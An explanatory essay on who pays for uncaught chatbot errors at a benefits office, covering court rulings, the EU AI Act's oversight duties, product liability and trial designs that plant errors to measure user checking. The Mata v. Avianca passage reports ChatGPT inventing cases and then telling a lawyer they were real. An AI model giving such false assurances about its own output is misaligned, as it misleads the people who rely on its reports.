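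Air Canada argued that a customer misled by its chatbot could have found the correct rule on another page of its website. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia said the airline hadn't explained why customers should double-check one part of its website against another, when they had no way of knowing which part was right. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

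The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but the reasoning applies well to the benefits office. A link to the manual makes checking easier for a claimant, but it may not excuse a wrong answer above the link.

A public body may have a defence that an airline lacks. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder had asked a government employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He relied on the employee's outdated answer and lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court held that wrong advice from an official can't entitle anyone to public money that a statute doesn't provide. A claimant who relies on a public office's AI assistant could therefore bear the cost of its error, even with every reason to trust it. An office that wants to prevent this has to compensate claimants voluntarily, where the law allows.

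### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Professionals can't hand their duty to check over to software. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

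Fines have since grown. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. If an hour of checking costs $300, it is worthwhile once the chance of such a fine exceeds 3%. The court refused to make him pay the other side's legal costs, partly because their lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either. So in practice, recipients of a filing are also expected to check it, at their own clients' expense.

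Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions dealing with AI-invented material. By spring 2026 it held more than 1,000 cases from around the world, many involving people who had no lawyer, so the threat of sanctions hasn't stopped the problem. We can't tell from the database how common the problem is, because it includes only inventions that somebody caught, and nobody knows how many filings AI has helped to write.

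Bar associations, including the American Bar Association in Formal Opinion 512, mostly apply existing duties of competence and candour to AI. How strictly courts interpret those duties largely determines whether lawyers still save time after checking AI answers.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides the duty between the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it, known as the deployer, but only for uses the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority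 and support.

In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A separate rule in Article 50 kept its start date of August 2026. It requires a chatbot to make clear that it is an AI unless this is obvious, but doesn't require a warning that answers may be wrong.

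The list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits. An assistant that only explains the rules is probably not covered. If it asked the claimant for her age and applied the rule to her case, its answer would be safer, but it would also come closer to evaluating her eligibility. If the office puts the system into service under its own name, the office may also count as the provider and have both sets of duties.

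Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, since planted errors misled even the trained physicians in Pakistan. The Act sets no minimum checking rate or detection rate for overseers. It explicitly requires a second check only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. An office could satisfy the wording of Article 26 with a trained reviewer who has two minutes per answer and misses most errors, although a regulator might object that the reviewer lacks the "necessary support".

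The Act also does little for people already harmed. The Munich court found that, under the Act, the publishers could at most complain to a regulator.

### What the new product liability rules change

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for Europeans injured by faulty software to get compensation. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise from updates under their control. Free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

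An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but she does have to prove a defect, damage and a link between them. The directive makes this easier in two ways. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to rebut the presumption.

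Terms of use can't exclude this liability. A warning can affect the level of safety that people are entitled to expect, but the directive's preamble says that warnings alone don't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property that people use only for professional purposes, and data that they use for those purposes even if they also use it privately. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, so it would not help a claimant who loses €100 in benefits. The Munich publishers couldn't use it because only natural persons can claim.

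Even when an AI answer causes physical injury, product liability may not cover it. Suppose a chatbot recommends a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg and a patient follows the advice. The software is a product, but according to the preamble, information is not. Under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held in *KRONE-Verlag* (2021) that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A company could argue that its chatbot's answer is information too. The patient could reply that the fault lies in the software that produced the answer. That seems the better argument, but no court has settled the question. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made other claims about AI easier to prove.

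### Who should pay for an uncaught error

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The office can most cheaply avoid errors about the medical travel rule, because it can check its standard answer once for everyone, while the claimant can most cheaply avoid errors about her age. A sensible division would hold the office liable for misstating the rule and leave the claimant to bear the consequences of giving a wrong age.

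Liability gives the person who can check a reason to care about someone else's loss. The caseworker's two-minute check cost €0.50 and was worth €4.50 if she counted the claimant's whole €100 loss. If the office had to compensate claimants for errors, it would have reason to pay for that check, but only if more than about one in nine of those harmed sought compensation. Below that rate, the expected compensation is less than the cost of checking, so the office saves money by letting errors through and paying the few who complain. Most people won't go to a tribunal over €100, so an office that is serious about errors needs to make compensation easy to claim.

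Defamation is harder to fit into Calabresi's scheme, because no single person can easily do the whole check. The Aachen doctor knew immediately that the conviction wasn't his, but he found out about the answer only by luck. Google could see the answers but may have had no reason to suspect this one. Requiring a check after a complaint combines what each of them knows, but it comes too late for people who have already read the answer. Some of those errors are easy to catch earlier. For example, software could have detected that no linked page connected the Munich publishers with the other companies.

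The main argument for letting companies rely on warnings is that useful tools might otherwise disappear. Suppose an answer saves its reader €0.20 worth of time and earns the company €0.01, and one answer in 100,000 does €5,000 of damage to somebody's reputation. The average harm is €0.05 per answer, a quarter of what the reader gains but five times what the company earns. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would withdraw the service even though it does more good than damage.

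That objection is serious when applied to making developers pay damages for every error, but much weaker against the Munich injunction, which orders Google to stop making certain claims about two companies. Google told the court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. Companies also have less drastic options than withdrawal, such as checking more strictly when an answer accuses a named person or business of a crime.

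A warning also can't count as consent from somebody who never saw it. Walters had not agreed to anything when Riehl typed his question, and neither had the publishers or the doctor. A warning helps them only if it stops readers from believing the answer. The evidence that standing disclaimers change behaviour is weak, so a court that gives weight to one should ask for proof that readers of that product took notice of it. There was such proof in Riehl's case.

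## Testing whether a design reduces uncaught errors

It takes a trial to find out whether a warning changes what readers do, or whether any other design reduces uncaught errors. The benefits office would give some users its current design and others a new one, include some answers it knows to be wrong, and count how many of those each group accepts.

### Running the trial

The caseworker experiment by Gosciak and colleagues is a good model. The researchers produced 770 multiple-choice questions about the kinds of mistakes that auditors find in food-assistance cases, and two experts confirmed each answer. One question asks whether a client can deduct transport to a medical appointment. Each caseworker answered 45 questions. Some caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggestions, and the researchers controlled how many of those suggestions were wrong, from none to 21.

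The office could do something similar on a smaller scale:

1. Collect a few hundred real questions, and have two people who know the rules agree on the right answer to each.
2. Take the wrong answers from mistakes the assistant has actually made, because invented ones may be easier to spot.
3. Keep the share of wrong answers close to the assistant's real error rate.
4. Assign users to the designs at random.
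5. Let them use the manual, the web and their colleagues, as they would on a normal day.
6. For each answer, record whether the user accepted it, how long she took, and who else spent time on it.

The last record matters because a design can save one person time by taking up another's. If a caseworker finishes two minutes sooner by telling her client to look up the rule himself, the design has only moved the work to him.

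The test cases should be invented, so that no real client acts on a planted error. They should also include some surprising but correct answers alongside the errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends this because people can score well by doubting everything if the test counts only caught errors.

Participants should answer in their own words. The chatbot behind the Los Angeles experiment got 85% of a set of questions right as multiple choice but only 76% when it had to write out its answers. Passi and colleagues point out that most studies of reliance treat an AI answer as entirely right or entirely wrong, and free answers also let the office avoid this problem. The bus-fare answer is right for only some clients, so the office should score what the caseworker finally tells the client in front of her.

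The office shouldn't tell participants after each question whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that such feedback helps people learn when to rely on AI. It is therefore useful in training, but claimants rarely get any, so a trial that provided it would make them look better at checking than they are.

### Trust, clicks and overall accuracy

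Trust ratings are easy to collect but are a poor measure of errors. In Los Angeles, caseworkers' perception of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw an AI-written explanation let the most errors through and also trusted the AI's answers most, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for those who saw passages and 4.1 for those who had the full article.

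Asking people whether they have enough information to judge an answer is no better. When Warren and colleagues asked this, the average rating was 3.44 out of 5 for right answers and 3.37 for wrong ones.

The number of links people click can rise or fall without changing how many errors they catch. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people who saw a diagram of the AI's reasoning clicked far fewer links than people who didn't, but they accepted 51.9% of wrong answers, compared with 51.7% for the others. A design that forces everyone to open the source would raise the click rate to 100% even if nobody read it.

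Overall accuracy is a poor measure of uncaught errors when most answers are right. If 5% of answers are wrong, a user who accepts everything makes the right decision 95% of the time and lets through 50 errors per 1,000 answers. A user who catches 70% of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the right ones lets through only 15 errors per 1,000, yet her accuracy is lower, at 93.75%.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

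A design can reduce the number of wrong answers people accept by helping them tell wrong answers from right ones, or just by making them more suspicious. Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory. The first raises a person's sensitivity, and the second lowers her threshold, which is how much doubt she needs before she rejects an answer.

Suppose the office tests two new designs, A and B, against its current one.

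| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current design | 50% | 90% | 1.28 |
| Design A | 40% | 90% | 1.53 |
| Design B | 40% | 85% | 1.29 |

The score comes from a standard formula:

sensitivity = *z*(share of wrong answers rejected) − *z*(share of right answers rejected)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25, 15% becomes −1.04 and 10% becomes −1.28. For the current design, the sensitivity is 0 − (−1.28), or 1.28. A sensitivity of zero means a person rejects right and wrong answers equally often.

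Design A makes users better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while design B makes them more suspicious without improving that ability. In a month with 500 wrong answers, either design leads users to accept 50 fewer of them, but with design B users also reject 475 more right answers. Design B is therefore worth having only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 9.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

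Both effects appear in Bo and colleagues' logic questions. Sensitivity, calculated from their switching rates, was 0.26 with plain advice, 0.36 with red marks on doubtful words, and 0.70 with the disclaimer. The marks raised sensitivity only slightly, so they mostly made people more suspicious. The one-sentence disclaimer worked surprisingly well, but its benefit didn't extend to the jar task.

The same calculation changes the picture of Irons and colleagues' experiment. Sensitivity was about 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with the AI's explanation. People who read the explanation were nearly as good as the others at telling right from wrong, but they needed much more doubt before they rejected anything. (These scores use group averages, which can differ somewhat from the average of individual scores.)

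Individual scores need a small correction, because a user who catches all four of her planted errors has a rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number of errors, which gives 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

Software that checks answers needs the same test, because if the office counted only caught errors, it could buy a checker that rejects nearly everything. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Between them, the models caught over 99% of the bad recommendations. But one model also rejected 58% of the good ones, and 96% when they came with a detailed account of the checks an AI had supposedly made. These accounts barely changed the results for the two most advanced models, both versions of Claude.

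Extra suspicion can help or hurt, depending on whether the AI or the person is more accurate. According to the signal detection model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate and can hurt them when the person is. The AI is more accurate than a claimant asking about deductions, but it may be less accurate than an expert asked about a rule she applies every day.

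### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the office wants to detect a fall in the acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 40%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

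where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates. With 0.5 and 0.4, this comes to 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because a trusting user tends to accept wrong answers and a sceptical one tends to reject them. If each person sees four wrong answers and the correlation between her judgments is 0.2, the office has to multiply the number of judgments it needs by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.6. It then needs 616 judgments per group, which means 154 people.

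Realistic error rates make testing a design harder. If only 5% of answers are wrong, a person has to read 80 answers, on average, to see four wrong ones.

| Wrong answers per person | Answers each person reads | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 385 |
| 2 | 40 | 231 |
| 4 | 80 | 154 |
| 8 | 160 | 116 |

The office needs at least 77 people per group, however many answers each person reads. At the 37 seconds per question typical in Los Angeles, 80 answers take 49 minutes, and longer if people look things up.

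*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* did not find that labels reduced the acceptance of wrong answers, but it could have missed a reduction large enough to be useful to an office. Each group had 48 people, who each saw four wrong answers. Those 192 judgments carry about as much information as 120 independent ones, which gives roughly a one in three chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 40%. The researchers had planned for a larger effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 33%. Everyone also saw the same eight questions, so one odd question could have shifted the result. An office with several hundred questions can avoid that by giving each person a different selection.

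*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes the same kind of adjustment, treating 244 judgments about trust from 61 community health workers in India as equivalent to 140 to 190 independent judgments.

The office also has to recruit extra participants to allow for exclusions. The uncertainty study excluded 83 of its 275 recruits, mostly for failing screening or attention checks. At that rate, the office would need to start with about 220 people per group to finish with 154.

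Few offices have that many caseworkers. If each person tries both designs in random order, with four wrong answers under each, about 77 people in total are enough, because each person is compared with herself. But a caseworker who has just spent an hour naming the assumptions behind each answer may keep doing so after the prompt is gone, which would make the prompt look useless. Several small offices could instead run one trial together.

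Even a large trial can miss a harmful rise in how often people reject right answers. With 154 people per group and 80 answers each, the office could detect a rise from 10% to 15%. But right answers are so common that a rise of about half a percentage point would add 50 rejections a month, as many as the errors prevented. Detecting a rise that small would take nearly 58,000 independent judgments per group. The office should decide beforehand how many rejected right answers it would tolerate for each error prevented, and consider the full range of effects consistent with the trial's results.

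### Who gets better and who gets worse

A design can reduce uncaught errors on average and still harm one group of users. Suppose the office tests showing a passage from its English manual under each answer. Caseworkers and first-time claimants compare the passage with the answer and catch more errors. Claimants who read Amharic but not English can't follow the passage, but they take the official-looking text as a sign that somebody has checked the answer.

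| | Wrong answers a month | Accepted before | Accepted with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 250 | 100 (40%) | 60 (24%) |
| First-time claimants | 225 | 162 (72%) | 135 (60%) |
| Claimants who read Amharic | 50 | 40 (80%) | 45 (90%) |
| All users | 525 | 302 (58%) | 240 (46%) |

Overall, 62 fewer errors go uncaught, so an office that looked only at the total would introduce the passage for everyone. To detect the change among Amharic readers, the office needs about 79 of them in each group. If they make up 5% of users, a random sample of 154 people would include about eight, so the office has to recruit Amharic readers specifically.

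Results should also be reported separately for people with different expertise, and it again helps to distinguish sensitivity from the threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in Britain whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. People who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people working alone, although overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. Those who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling whether the theme was there, but their threshold was no different. Similarly, a caseworker's knowledge may help her recognize errors in an answer without making her more likely to check for them.

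The difficulty of the question also matters. On questions that caseworkers in Los Angeles found easy, a right suggestion from the chatbot raised their accuracy from 75% to 85%, and a wrong one cut it to 30%. The chatbot therefore helped on easy questions only if it was right more than about 81% of the time, compared with 17% on hard questions. The 81% figure comes from only four questions, but it suggests that an assistant could help newcomers while making experts worse at what they already know.

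Time pressure is the easiest condition to leave out of a trial, because participants usually have a quiet hour. The office could give half of each group a queue of waiting clients. A step that works on a calm morning may fail when eight people are waiting, because the caseworker clicks through it.

The office should choose these comparisons before it sees the results. If it makes 12 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference by luck alone is 46%.

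### What existing tests show about each design

The broadest evidence predates widespread chatbot use. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

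It did matter whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse. In one set of experiments with an AI that was 73% accurate, people identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI.

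The meta-analysis measured overall performance, which can hide changes in uncaught errors. Most of the systems it covered were also very different from current assistants. Its main result probably still applies to the benefits office, where a claimant can improve an answer that depends on her own circumstances but is much less likely to improve one about the rule.

The table lists the most useful evidence for each design. Percentages in different rows aren't comparable because the tasks differ.

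| Design | Best evidence, and share of AI answers that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Time | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk label (marks on words) | Bo and colleagues, about half; *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, half | 38%, against 56% without; 57%, against 52% | 48%, against 34%; 11%, against 17% | No clear difference in the second study | User |
| Source check (passages) | Irons and colleagues, 30% | 19%, against 26% with the full document | 16%, against 9% | 33 seconds, against 46 | User reads, office maintains documents |
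| Source check (AI explanation) | Irons and colleagues, 30% | 60%, against 26% with the full document | 2%, against 9% | 25 seconds, against 46 | User reads, office maintains documents |
| Friction | Buçinca and colleagues, 25% | 48%, against 64% with explanations only | Possibly about 5 points more | Up to 30 seconds of waiting | User, or employer for staff |
| Staff review | Gosciak and colleagues, 0% to 47% | 82% led to a wrong final answer, against 62% unaided | 27% led to a wrong final answer, against 62% unaided | 37 seconds, against 38 unaided | Office |
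| Approved text for common questions | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Office |

Several of these differences could be due to chance, including the increase in how often people rejected right answers when shown Bo and colleagues' marks. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje et al. (2026) found that adding friction, by delaying the AI's input and showing it selectively, reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often.

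Bo and colleagues also compared labels with a form of friction in which GPT-4o argued for an answer without stating it. People resisted bad advice better than they did with plain advice, but they took significantly longer. On the jar task, they also relied less on good advice.

Nearly all of these tests used far more errors than an office would see. The label studies also used old models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the friction experiment simulated its AI. The choice of AI matters less than it might seem, because the researchers chose which answers were wrong, and people's reactions to a wrong answer don't depend on which model wrote it. But newer models may make subtler mistakes, which people would catch less often than the published detection rates suggest.

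The Los Angeles experiment is the exception on error rates, since 51 of its caseworkers saw suggestions that were 96% to 100% correct. Those caseworkers answered correctly only 76% of the time, although they would have scored at least 96% by accepting every suggestion. An office that had such caseworkers review a good assistant's answers before claimants received them could make the answers much worse.

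These caseworkers had no manual, though, and nobody had told them how accurate their chatbot was. The office could easily provide both a manual and the accuracy rate. It could also tell reviewers to change an answer only when they can point to the rule that contradicts it, which should protect right answers without stopping anyone from correcting a wrong one.

### What the office should choose

For the caseworker, the best choice is to show a quoted passage from the manual beside each answer, with its date and no verdict, because she knows enough to compare the two. Nava, the company that built the Los Angeles chatbot, reports that staff who tested it said they would trust it more if they could see the exact source text instead of a link to a long document. Greater trust may not help them catch errors, so the office should still test whether the passage does. The office could also add a required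 step, such as naming what the answer assumes about the client, but only for answers that would change what somebody receives.

The first-time claimant needs the office to do more of the checking. Staff should write and approve the answers to common questions. No trial has tested this, but the reasoning is simple and the work takes a few hours. For other questions, the assistant should ask for her age and any disability before it answers, then show the rule it applied and a phone number. If the office can keep its documents current, it should test whether adding a verdict above the passage helps her or just makes her accept more answers.

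For claimants who read only Amharic, the office should have its common answers translated professionally and have its Amharic speaker read any other answers about who qualifies. If those make up a fifth of the 500 monthly answers in Amharic and each takes five minutes, the reading will take a little over eight hours a month.

If the office can run only one trial, it should test the passage on caseworkers, because they read the most answers and pass errors on to clients who have no chance to check them.

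### Monitoring after launch

A trial that lasts an hour or so can't show how people's habits change over months. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of the Los Angeles chatbot that included a 14-week pilot in real use, reports that use tended to decline. Nava found that some staff ran benefit checks only once or twice a month and forgot the tool existed. Others worried about outdated rules and wanted a "last updated" date on every answer. A decline isn't necessarily bad if people go to the official website instead, so the office should ask them what they use now.

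To check whether caseworkers stay alert, the office can keep planting errors in their normal work while software replaces each one before it reaches a client. Detecting a drop from 70% to 55% in the share of planted errors they catch takes about 160 such errors in each period, and somewhat more if some caseworkers are much better than others. With ten caseworkers and quarterly periods, that is about five errors per caseworker each month, a small addition for someone who reads 2,000 answers a month.

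The office should also leave a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old design for the first year. If a required step becomes less effective because people have learned to click through it, the difference between the groups will shrink. Without the comparison group, a change in the model or the rules could hide that decline. Whenever the model or the rules change, staff should retest the assistant with the same questions in every language it answers.

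Claimants are harder to monitor, because the office can't plant errors in answers to people who may act on them. However, staff already find 13 or 14 real mistakes in the office's monthly sample of 300 answers. When they contact the claimants who received those answers to correct them, they can ask whether each claimant believed the answer and what she did as a result. If staff reach half of these claimants, they will have about 80 replies after a year, enough to estimate to within about 11 percentage points the share of wrong answers that claimants accept.
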